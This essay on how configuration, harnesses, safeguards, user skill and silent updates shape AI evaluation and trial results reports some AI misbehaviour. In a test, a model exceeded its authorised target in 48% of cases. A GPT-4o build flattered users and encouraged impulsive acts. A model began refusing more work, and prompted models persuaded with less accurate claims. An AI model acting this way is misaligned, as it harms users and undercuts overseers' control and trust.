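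OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion of old messages with summaries of the earlier conversation (compaction). On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about one sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest in a high score, but its explanation is plausible and it used the same games for both figures. Comparing 38.3% with the official 7.8%, which comes from a different set of games, would have made a threefold gain look fivefold.

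According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons between models fair. François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, was willing to accept different settings if testers clearly reported them and the cost.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward its own visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's features for managing context, which for GPT-6 Astra are retained reasoning and compaction.

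| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Every figure comes from the same model. Reasoning effort made almost no difference with the adapter. ARC Prize doesn't average over runs, so the gaps of one or two points in that column may be noise.

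The next version showed a similar gap. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November with a provider adapter. With the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize announcement quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). ARC Prize's list of results has no column for the harness. It gives 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July, 99.95% for GPT-6 in September and 100.00% for GPT-6.2.

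Many people made that comparison, but The Next Web pointed out that the scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness alone, the best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still about an eightfold improvement. Comparing scores across harnesses makes it look almost thirteenfold.

Which harness is better depends on the question. The adapter score is more useful to a company that plans to use OpenAI's models with OpenAI's own software, because it is closer to the performance the company will get. The choice is harder for a researcher comparing models from several companies. Adapters differ between companies, so adapter scores reflect the quality of each model's context management as well as the quality of the model. The standard harness removes that difference, but it isn't necessarily neutral. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so removing it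 may hurt them more than models trained differently. Publishing both scores with clear labels, which is now ARC Prize's policy, seems better than choosing one.

Other companies report similar jumps. Strands Agents, which makes scaffold software, ran Claude Opus 5 with its own harness and reported 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The company was advertising its product, and the two scores probably come from different games, because ARC Prize keeps the games behind its official scores private.

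Developers often release a new model and a new scaffold together. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it also updated the software that the model uses to operate a computer. OpenAI reported that tasks on Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, took a little over half as long as with the existing GPT-5.6 Sol product. Customers care about the combined speedup, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the software.

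A record of the scaffold should include the software's name and version, and preferably its code. It should also state what information the model keeps between steps, what happens when the conversation gets too long, how often the model may retry, and when the software ends a run. Spending limits should be recorded too, because a cap can cause a run to fail that would eventually have succeeded. ARC Prize, for example, decided to cap the cost of each game after Claude Opus 4.8 exceeded the organization's $10,000 testing limit.

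### Safeguards

Safeguards include filters that block some requests or answers and monitors that stop an agent mid-task. OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases "without production safeguards", and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%.

The 48% describes a model without the safeguards applied to customers' requests, so it can't be read as the rate for the product. OpenAI's sentence also doesn't make clear whether GPT-6 Astra had safeguards during the test. If it did, some of the improvement could come from the safeguards rather than from a difference between the models.

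Safeguards can affect ordinary capability tests too. Suppose a model could answer 90 of 100 toxicology questions correctly, but a filter blocks 20 of those 90. If the researchers count blocked answers as wrong, the score is 70%, which fairly describes the product's performance but underestimates the model's ability to answer the questions. Researchers should record which safeguards were on, how many answers they blocked, and how the scoring treated them.

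### Why small losses don't simply multiply

Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how several weak choices could combine. They start with Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, with maximum reasoning and an average over 25 trials. They then estimate what fraction of performance remains after each weaker choice:

- 0.90 for reasoning
- 0.88 for tier
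- 0.53 for scaffold
- 0.69 for tools

These four factors multiply to about 0.29. Including the illustration's remaining factors lowers the product to about 0.12, which would mean a score of about 10% on the benchmark. The general point about compounding is arithmetically correct. Nine factors of 0.95 leave 63% of the original performance, and nine factors of 0.90 leave 39%.

But nobody measured the 0.12, and Gringras and Salahshoor are open about its weaknesses. They interpolated some of the numbers, and each of the four factors listed above also involves a change of model. The reasoning comparison goes from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4, and the tier comparison goes from Opus 4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which belongs to an earlier generation. The scaffold comparison then moves to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the tools comparison moves from there to GPT-4o. Some of the roughly 50% loss in the scaffold comparison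 (a factor of 0.53) therefore comes from the older model rather than the poor scaffold.

The multiplication also assumes that each choice lowers the score by the same fraction whatever the other settings are. ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra show how badly this assumption can fail. The model scored 98.6% at maximum effort with the adapter. At low effort with the adapter, it scored 98.0%, or 0.99 of that score. At maximum effort on the standard harness, it scored 62.7%, or 0.64 of it. If the two losses were independent, low effort on the standard harness would give about 98.6% × 0.99 × 0.64, or 62%, but the actual score was 17.5%.

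The predicted score can also be too low. At low effort, switching from the adapter to the standard harness reduced the score from 98.0% to 17.5%, a ratio of 0.18. On the standard harness, lowering effort from maximum to low reduced the score from 62.7% to 17.5%, a ratio of 0.28. Multiplying the two ratios predicts a score of about 5%, far below the actual 17.5%, because each ratio already includes the harm from combining the two weak settings.

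One likely reason for the interaction is that a model that keeps its earlier reasoning has less to work out on each turn, so it needs less effort. A team that suspects such an interaction should test the combinations. Testing two harnesses at six effort levels requires 12 conditions. Testing each change separately from a single baseline would have required only seven, but would have missed the collapse at low effort.

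### A completed record

Suppose a team wants to know how often a fictional model, Medley 4 Large, gives the right diagnosis in 200 written cases. In its record of the configuration, the team distinguishes the settings it chose from those it couldn't change, and writes "none" where a blank might be unclear.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dates of runs | 5–9 October 2026 |
| Model and tier | medley-4-large-2026-09-14, a fixed snapshot; the largest of three Medley 4 models |
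| Access route | Provider's own API, standard paid account; no app |
| System prompt | 41 words, full text in the appendix; unchanged throughout |
| User prompt | One template, full text in the appendix; chosen from six templates on 40 other cases |
| Worked examples | None |
| Reasoning effort | High (provider's default: medium); limit of 32,000 tokens, which 3 answers reached |
| Sampling | Provider's default; this model has no adjustable temperature or seed |
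| Number of runs | 10 per case, 2,000 answers in all; the score is the average |
| Tools and search | None; search off because 60 of the cases are available online |
| Scaffold | None; one request per answer, in a new conversation, with no retries after a wrong answer |
| Safeguards | Provider's standard filters on; they blocked 12 answers, which count as wrong |
| Scoring | Two doctors compare each answer with the reference diagnosis; a third settles disagreements |

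## From a tailored assistant to the default product

Most chatbot users write no system prompt, prepare no reference material and have no training in using the tool. Researchers often supply some or all of these. Contractor and Reyes (2026) point out in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* that many education trials test customised systems, which reveal less about the chatbots students actually use.

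A few experiments have given two or more configurations to similar people, which shows how much the tailoring mattered. In some, the tailored version did better, and in one it avoided a harm that the plainer version caused. In others, the tailoring made little difference or backfired.

### A maths tutor with and without safeguards

In autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran four 90-minute maths sessions at a large high school in Turkey for *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in PNAS in 2025). In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems without help.

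The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period. Control classes had only their textbooks and notes. Students with "GPT Base" also had a chat window connected to GPT-4. Students with "GPT Tutor" had the same window and model, but a much longer system prompt. The main sample had 839 students.

The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reprints both prompts. The GPT Base prompt contained the current problem and directions to tutor the student while carefully following the student's instructions. The GPT Tutor prompt added the correct solution, the mistakes students often make and advice on responding to them, all prepared by teachers. It also included directions never to give the full solution, and to ask what the student had tried before offering a hint.

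The table shows each version's effect compared with the control classes, in points out of 100, with approximate 95% intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Practice, with AI (control average 28.4) | +13.7 (7.6 to 19.8) | +36.1 (29.8 to 42.4) |
| Exam, without AI (control average 32.1) | −5.4 (−9.7 to −1.1) | −0.4 (−2.9 to 2.1) |

Both versions helped students while they had access to them. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored about 17% below the control group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the control group. A study of GPT Tutor alone would have found no sign that AI harms learning, and readers might have assumed that an ordinary chat interface was also harmless.

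Average exam scores differed by 5.0 points, or 0.18 standard deviations, between the two versions. The model and the interface were the same, so the difference comes from the prompt. The trial can't show which part of the prompt mattered, because GPT Tutor's prompt both supplied the correct answers and told the model to withhold them.

There is some indirect evidence that withholding answers did more for the exam scores than the teachers' solutions did. Students' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" When Bastani and colleagues sent that message ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, GPT Base answered correctly only 51% of the time. If its faulty reasoning had misled students, they should have done worse on the exam problems that resembled the ones it got wrong. The researchers found no significant sign of this. Students had probably copied the answers without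 working through them, in which case correct answers wouldn't have taught them much either. The teachers' solutions probably explain more of the gap in practice scores, which GPT Base's errors did lower.

GPT Base was plainer than GPT Tutor, but it wasn't the default product. Its prompt told the model to act as a tutor and included the problem, and staff stopped students from opening other websites. The effect of ordinary ChatGPT on homework could be larger or smaller than the −5.4 in the table.

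Students also misjudged how the tools had affected them. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. A survey of user satisfaction would therefore have missed the difference between the two versions.

### A tool for preparing for a doctor's visit

A more recent trial made a similar comparison in health care. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that helps patients prepare for an appointment. The researchers all worked for Google, and the trial ran in the Google Health app from November 2025 to May 2026. Every participant talked to the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only the system prompt varied.

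The control prompt told the model to answer health questions without giving medical advice, and to keep a running summary for the visit. With the tailored prompts, the model led people through a sequence of steps. It asked about their situation, explained what was likely to happen at the appointment, answered questions and suggested what to raise with the doctor. One tailored prompt asked for shorter replies than the other, and the main analysis combines the two.

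Among survey respondents, 73.8% of those who used the tailored tool said they felt prepared afterwards, compared with 57.0% of those who used the control chatbot. Given the number of responses, the 95% interval for that gap is roughly 5 to 29 percentage points. Doctors who didn't know which version they were reading rated 67.2% of the tailored conversations as comprehensive, compared with 50.6% of the control conversations. They rated safety about equally high in both groups.

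The trial is useful because it changed only the instructions, but its analysis left out most participants. The researchers randomised 5,960 people, of whom 1,656 started using the tool and 802 remained in the analysis. Among those who started, the analysis kept 50% of the people with the tailored tool and 42% of those with the control chatbot, mainly because it excluded conversations that were empty, weren't about health or began outside the intended part of the app. The remaining groups differed somewhat. For instance, 35% of the tailored conversations concerned a visit to a specialist, against 23% of the control conversations. People with the tailored tool still reported feeling better prepared after the researchers adjusted for the type of visit and other characteristics, so the imbalance probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

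Feeling prepared is also not the same as having a better appointment. Of the people who answered a survey two weeks later, only 59 had seen a doctor, and the two groups' answers about the visit didn't differ significantly. Patients' and doctors' ratings of the same conversations weren't significantly correlated.

Tan and colleagues chose a minimal control prompt to approximate what people get when they don't write a careful prompt. A real default chatbot may be better than this control because it might, for example, suggest a diagnosis, which the control prompt forbade. The gap between the tailored tool and the product patients would otherwise use could therefore be smaller than the trial suggests, at least for patients who value a suggested diagnosis.

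### Prompting, training and scale in political persuasion

Tailoring can include extra training as well as instructions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) measured the effects of both. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 UK adults either talked about a political issue with one of 19 models or joined a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue on a 100-point scale. A model's effect is the difference in average rating between the people who talked to it and the control group.

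The experimenters varied the prompt, the model and the training separately.

| Change | Added effect on opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Prompt that stresses facts and evidence, instead of "Be as persuasive as you can" | +2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) |
| Reward model picks each reply, open models | +2.32 (p < 0.001) |
| Reward model picks each reply, commercial models | +0.63 (p = 0.003) |
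| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, open models | +0.26 (p = 0.23) |
| Information about the participant | +0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) |

The reward model in this table is a second AI model, which the researchers trained on earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the main model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one the reward model predicted would be most persuasive. With this addition, a small open model that can run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

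The developer's own training mattered even more. A March 2025 build of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 build, although the researchers believed the two were the same size. That is more than the 3.2 points they would predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

In this study, adding the right sentence to a prompt, which anyone can do, increased persuasion more than a tenfold increase in computing power did. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination they tested.

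Even the average combination is far from the default product, because the researchers told every model to change the participant's mind. No group talked to an ordinary chatbot without that instruction. The study therefore shows how persuasive a campaign could make these models, but gives little idea of what happens when somebody asks a default chatbot about housing policy.

### Where plain versions do as well or better

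An ordinary chatbot can also help people learn. In spring 2025, Contractor and Reyes gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They let some students use any AI tool and provided a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o. The others had to work without AI. All the students then took a test without any help.

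Students in the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group's 56.3%, an effect of 0.28 standard deviations (p = 0.021). A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though the evidence is weaker (p = 0.068). Cheating may explain some of the first result. Students in the AI group broke the rules of the first test more often, and excluding those who admitted it lowers the effect to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

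The result is compatible with the harm from GPT Base, because the Middlebury students were older, already used AI a great deal and had to produce an essay rather than solve maths problems. It does show that a plain chatbot's effect on learning varies, so researchers can't measure it once and assume it holds everywhere.

Tailoring can also fail to help. Bassner and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT with Iris, a programming tutor that gives hints and withholds full solutions. According to *Study Results*, a page from the Technical University of Munich (TUM), where the researchers developed Iris, 91 students used Iris, 88 used ChatGPT and 96 had no AI during a 90-minute exercise. TUM's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* reports that both AI groups scored higher than the control group on the exercise, but neither understood the concepts better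 afterwards. Withholding full solutions brought no detectable learning benefit in this trial, perhaps because it was a single short session or because ChatGPT hadn't harmed learning.

In the persuasion study, two prompts based on expert techniques were significantly less persuasive than the one-line instruction. One used moral reframing, a technique from political psychology that presents a position in terms of the listener's own values. The other used "deep canvassing", a method from door-to-door campaigning. The most persuasive prompt, which told the model to use facts and evidence, reduced accuracy. Under that prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 build of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Whether the tailored version is "better" therefore depends on which outcome the researchers measure.

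A default product may also run on a stronger model than the tailored assistant does. If a school builds a tutor on one model and keeps it on that model, the free chatbot may become better than the tutor at the provider's next upgrade, however good the school's instructions are.

*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant differences in learning between AI platforms. This is only weak evidence that configuration matters less than the Turkish trial suggests, because the meta-analysis compared platforms rather than tailored and plain versions. It also drew its results from different studies, and differences in their students, tasks and tests can easily hide an effect of 0.18 standard deviations.

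### The gap due to users

In the Turkish and Google trials, similar people used different configurations. Researchers can also keep the model the same and change who uses it. Bean and colleagues at Oxford did this in a trial of medical advice published in Nature Medicine in 2026. They tested language models alone on medical scenarios and also gave the same models to members of the public. The models did much better alone than people did with their help. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes the trial as the largest user study of its kind and warns that the models tend to give inaccurate and inconsistent information.

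This kind of gap can arise at several points in a conversation. Researchers who test a model alone paste in the whole case, while a patient may leave out the symptom that matters, or ask a question that is vague or assumes the wrong illness. Even if the model mentions the right condition, the patient still has to pick it out from the other suggestions and act on it. A better model would help with some of these problems, but a model-only test doesn't measure any of them.

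The Turkish trial allows a similar rough comparison. When students asked GPT Base for the answer, it was correct 51% of the time, while students who had it averaged 42 out of 100 on the practice problems. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because human graders marked the students' work against a rubric and students didn't have to ask about every problem. Even so, the students had a tool that would have scored higher on its own.

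Users often write poorer prompts than researchers, who usually know what a good answer looks like and have tried several wordings. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that students often lack the skills to manage their own learning, so they struggle to write useful questions. The paper describes a tutoring platform that chooses each student's next practice problem, and a test of it with 770 students at ten high schools in Taipei. Every student had the same chatbot and course material, and only the method of ordering the problems varied. Choosing problems automatically can reduce reliance on the user's skill, as can asking users for information they might have left out, which GPT Tutor and the Google tool did.

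Because a configuration can make up for lack of skill, researchers can't always divide a gap neatly into a part due to users and a part due to configuration. Suppose a team tests a diagnosis aid under four conditions and finds these shares of correct diagnoses:

| | Untrained users | Trained users |
|---|---|---|
| Default chatbot | 50% | 68% |
| Tailored assistant | 70% | 76% |

The gap between untrained users of the default and trained users of the tailored assistant is 26 points. If the team trains people first, training adds 18 points and the configuration adds 8. If it introduces the tailored assistant first, the configuration adds 20 points and training adds 6. Both calculations are correct. The 20-point figure applies to a hospital that can't train its staff, and the 8-point figure to one whose staff are already skilled. A trial that tests only the tailored assistant with trained users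 provides neither figure.

### Training and guidance as part of the treatment

If researchers teach participants how to use an AI system, they are testing the system and the lesson together. Paskov and colleagues include "leveling AI literacy" among the solutions that practitioners propose for differences in users' skill. This can make a trial more precise, because less of the variation in scores comes from differences in experience with AI. It also makes the trial less like default use, where those differences remain.

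Contractor and Reyes identified six experiments that each steered people towards different ways of using the same AI tool. The steering raised later test scores in four of them, by 0.18 standard deviations in the Turkish trial, 0.22 in an experiment with written guidance, 0.78 in one with a structured sequence of prompts, and 0.13 to 0.14 in one that required students to take notes. It didn't raise scores in the Iris trial or in another experiment with written guidance, although the guidance in the latter led students to paste in fewer questions.

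A short set of instructions to users can therefore matter about as much as a system prompt, but it doesn't work reliably.

People also differ in how they use AI when nobody steers them. At Middlebury, a research assistant read the students' conversations and found that 61% of AI users only worked with the AI, mostly by asking for explanations, while 9% only had it do the work for them. While they had the AI, the second group wrote essays 1.5 standard deviations better than the control group's. A week later, without AI, that advantage had disappeared. This is weak evidence by itself, because the comparison isn't randomised and the second group had only a handful of students, but it fits the behaviour of students who asked GPT Base for the answer. If a default product attracts more users who have the AI do the work for them than a trial did, its average effect on learning will probably be worse.

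### Offering an assistant and making people use it

A trial may also overstate a product's effect by requiring people to use it. In the persuasion study, participants had to exchange at least two messages with the AI to collect their fee, and the conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear how many people would choose such a demanding political conversation outside a survey.

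*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) cites evidence that people engage with self-directed digital mental health tools much less in ordinary life than in trials. Even in the Google trial, only 28% of the people who agreed to take part and were randomised ever started using the tool. The survey results come from a self-selected part of that group, so an insurer can't use them to predict what would happen if it sent the tool to all its members.

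The effect of offering AI is an average over people who use it and people who don't. At Middlebury, about 70% of the students who were allowed to use AI did. Permission raised scores by 7.2 points on average, while the estimated effect on students who used AI because they had permission was 10.4 points. If only 20% of students at another college used AI when allowed, and each gained 10.4 points, allowing it would raise the average score by about 2 points. The gain per user might also differ, since students who choose to use AI where few others do may be unusually keen or desperate.

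A trial that requires people to use a chatbot can hide benefits as well as harms. It takes away the choice they have in ordinary life to avoid the chatbot for tasks they know it does badly.

### When a tailored trial shows what is achievable

Researchers who test a tailored assistant can reply that they want to know what AI can do for people when somebody sets it up well, not to describe ordinary use. A single sound trial can support that kind of claim. For instance, the GPT Tutor results are good evidence that giving students GPT-4 didn't have to cause the harm seen with GPT Base.

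The reply is strongest when the reader can reproduce the whole treatment. The Turkish teachers prepared solutions and lists of common mistakes for their 57 practice problems, which covered about 15% of one semester's maths in each of three grades. At the same rate, covering the whole semester in all three grades would take about 380 problems, which a school system could prepare but a student at home couldn't.

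A school would also have to reproduce the supervision. During the trial, staff watched for students using other websites, so a student who wanted the answer had nowhere else to ask. At home, a student who gets a hint from GPT Tutor can paste the same problem into an ordinary chatbot. The benefit of withholding answers may then disappear, even though the tutor hasn't changed.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) tested tailored tools under more ordinary conditions. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics, from spring 2025 to spring 2026. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes with technical support from the researchers, who randomly assigned classes to introduce the tools immediately or a term later. The tools raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations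 (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59) on exams taken without AI.

Li and colleagues contrast this result with the harm that other major studies found, and attribute the difference to the instructors' knowledge of their students. That is plausible, but no group in the trial used a general chatbot, so it can't show that the instructors' designs were the reason. At Middlebury, off-the-shelf ChatGPT produced an effect of similar size, though in a single session rather than over a whole term.

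The missing group matters less to a university deciding whether to support its instructors in this way. Students in the control classes could presumably use public chatbots on their own. If so, the 0.32 is an estimate of what instructor-designed tools add to existing AI use, which is close to what the university needs to know. But the university would have to copy the process rather than buy one of the tools. The instructors produced 33 types of AI activity, from role-play to exam practice, and some kept rewriting their prompts during the term. The trial was too small to show which activities worked.

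Some trials of tailored assistants don't test whether they work better than a general chatbot, which readers may want to know. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports benefits from a purpose-built wellbeing assistant, but compared it with a waiting list. As the paper acknowledges, some of the effect may come from feeling supported or taking part at all. This comparison may be useful to a counselling service that has nothing else to offer, but it gives no reason to prefer the assistant to a free chatbot, which might also make people feel supported.

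The reply fails when someone cites a trial of a tailored assistant as evidence for the default product. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) argues that regulators should permit reliance on an AI system only within the scope of the evidence for it, including the workflow in which people will use it. By that standard, the GPT Tutor results could support a supervised tutor with teacher-written solutions, but not giving every student an ordinary GPT-4 chat window, which lowered exam scores in the one trial that tested both.

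## Keeping the model fixed while a study runs

Both groups in the Turkish maths trial used the same model over the same period, so the gap in their exam scores can be attributed to the prompts. In a longer study, the provider may change something about the AI partway through. Even a complete record of the configuration describes the AI only as it was on the day the record was written.

### A model that began refusing more

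Paskov and colleagues collected some of the best accounts of this problem by interviewing practitioners in July and August 2025. They found the first names through a quick literature review, then asked each person to suggest others (snowball sampling). Of the 53 people they approached, 16 agreed to talk. Fourteen of the 16 worked at US institutions, and only one worked for an AI company. A sample like this can show that a problem occurs, but not how common it is.

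When one interviewee's team began designing a cybersecurity study, publicly available models would run code and install Python tools. Later, the team saw "a lot more refusals from the same exact model" and could no longer get the earlier snapshot. The interviewee said that a team that ran a three-month study without noticing such an update would be "comparing apples and oranges". In a study of whether AI helps attackers, extra refusals could remove most of the measured uplift even if the model's underlying ability hadn't changed.

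Paskov and colleagues treat a change to the AI system during a study as a failure of intervention fidelity, because participants no longer receive the treatment that the study design describes. This can happen even if the researchers make no mistakes, since the model, its safety filters and the surrounding software can each change separately. Most of the interviewees had little way of knowing which version they were using. The risk is small in an afternoon laboratory study and much greater in a trial that lasts a school term.

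### Even and uneven changes

Suppose a 12-week trial takes in the same number of new participants each week and gives half of them, chosen at random, an AI tutor. The tutor raises test scores by 6 points. After week 8 the provider updates the model, and the effect rises to 12 points. The trial as a whole will report an effect of

(8 × 6 + 4 × 12) / 12 = 8 points.

This update reached all participants alike, since everyone who used the tutor in a given week had the same build. As in the trial where the doctors' AI changed partway through, the result is a sound average for the service over that period. It does not describe either build alone, including build 12, which a school that adopts the tutor now will get.

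If the team knows when the update happened, it can estimate the effects of 6 and 12 points separately, but with much less precision. If the estimate of 8 has a standard error of 2 points, the difference between the two separate estimates has a standard error of 2 × √4.5, or about 4.2 points. The team could easily mistake a doubling of the effect from 6 to 12 for chance variation.

An uneven change is worse because it can bias the comparison. Suppose a team compares a tutor that gives hints with one that gives full answers, and the two are equally good. Each raises scores by 6 points on the old build and by 12 on the new one. The team tests hints in weeks 1 to 6 and full answers in weeks 7 to 12, and the update again comes after week 8. The team will measure an effect of 6 points for hints and (2 × 6 + 4 × 12) / 6 = 10 points for full answers. It will conclude that full answers work better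 by 4 points, although the update caused the whole difference.

A control group in both halves of the trial doesn't solve this, because its members never use the model. If the two tutors had run side by side for all 12 weeks, each would have shown an effect of 8 and the difference would have been zero.

### How treatments change without notice

The best-documented silent update is the one OpenAI made to GPT-4o in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out a new build in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new build flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began returning everyone to an earlier build, which took about 24 hours. Someone who used ChatGPT throughout that week would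 have encountered the old build, the new build, the new build with an edited prompt, and then an earlier build, all under the name GPT-4o.

OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and didn't announce it. It had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024. It also tests candidate builds on a small number of users before a rollout, so one participant in a study could have a build that the others don't. The model could change again even after the rollback, since OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it was already testing new fixes.

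Researchers who use an API can have the same problem if they rely on an alias. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) measured how far ChatGPT encourages delusional thinking over 20-turn conversations with a simulated user. They tested the alias gpt-5-chat-latest twice, two months apart, and its behaviour completely reversed. They used only 14 conversation starters, so the size of the shift is uncertain, but the first result alone would have described a model that the alias apparently no longer reached two months later.

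One name can also cover two models on the same day. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, notes that when a request to Claude Fable 5 triggered a safeguard, Anthropic could send it to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. A participant who asks about algebra and one who asks about viruses may get answers from different models. In a misuse study, the switch would affect the requests that matter most. This routing is part of the treatment if the researchers want to measure the product's effect, but if they want to know what Fable 5 itself can do, they have to identify the rerouted requests.

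Faults in the provider's servers can change a treatment even if the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

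The routing bug also affected users unevenly. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had at least one misrouted message during the episode. On Amazon's cloud service, the misrouted share of requests never exceeded 0.18%. In a trial with 20 participants in the AI group, two or three could have had a noticeably worse assistant throughout, and the researchers would probably have blamed the participants' skills.

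A provider can also change a product's default settings. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates exposed users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to altered system prompts. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three separate changes that made Claude Code worse for some users in spring 2026. The company lowered the default reasoning effort to make the product faster. It introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. It then added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short, which lowered scores by 3% on one internal evaluation. The table shows how a study would have been affected if its participants used Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and left the effort level alone.

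| Dates in 2026 | Default effort | Deletion bug | Instruction to keep answers short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 March | High | No | No |
| 4–25 March | Medium | No | No |
| 26 March–6 April | Medium | Yes | No |
| 7–9 April | High | Yes | No |
| 10–15 April | High | No | No |
| 16–19 April | High | No | Yes |
| 20–30 April | High | No | No |

A two-month study would have covered seven periods and five different configurations. The changes did not affect the API, so researchers who called the same model directly would not have encountered them.

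### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

The idea that a model can change while keeping the same name became widely known in 2023. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On a test of whether numbers were prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

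In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Narayanan and Kapoor replied that a change in behaviour is not a loss of capability. A model acquires its capabilities mainly in pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat. Developers then fine-tune it regularly, which changes how it responds to a given prompt. The first version of the study had used 500 numbers, all of them prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March build nearly always answered "prime" and the June build nearly always answered "composite". Neither build was working out the answer, so testing only primes made a change in the usual guess look like a large drop in accuracy. The study had also counted code as a failure if the model added any text around it, without checking whether the code was correct.

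The figures of 84.0% and 51.1% come from a revised version with 500 primes and 500 composites, so the first criticism doesn't explain the fall. The fall still doesn't show that GPT-4 had lost an ability. The composites were randomly sampled from those between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which end in an even digit or a 5. The March build could get many of these right by following the prompt's instruction to think step by step and writing out a few easy checks. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors for this reason. The June build didn't follow the instruction. Its answers averaged 3.9 characters, down from 638, and nearly all of them were "No". A different prompt might have led it to write out the checks.

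Distinguishing behaviour from capability helps a team decide what to do after an update, since rewording a prompt may restore a behaviour but can't restore a lost capability. It doesn't fix a study already under way, because participants who used GPT-4 in March would have had a different treatment from those who used it in June, whether its behaviour or its capability had changed.

### Pinning, logging and running arms together

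The first safeguard is to pin the model by requesting a dated snapshot rather than an alias. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that they would also like providers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study, or to give researchers access to old snapshots in a secure environment. A team that uses a model with public weights can run its own copy, so it doesn't need such a guarantee.

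Pinning is a problem if the team wants to measure the effect of the default product, because providers offer snapshots through their APIs, where the same model may behave differently. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-4o both in the ChatGPT app and through an API alias that OpenAI provides for studying the app's behaviour. Harmful behaviours such as flattery and reinforcing delusions were nearly twice as intense through the API, and the app referred users to outside help 40 times as often. Moving a trial from the app to the API makes the treatment steadier, but it is no longer the treatment that ordinary users get. A team that needs the app has to accept that the treatment may change and focus on detecting changes.

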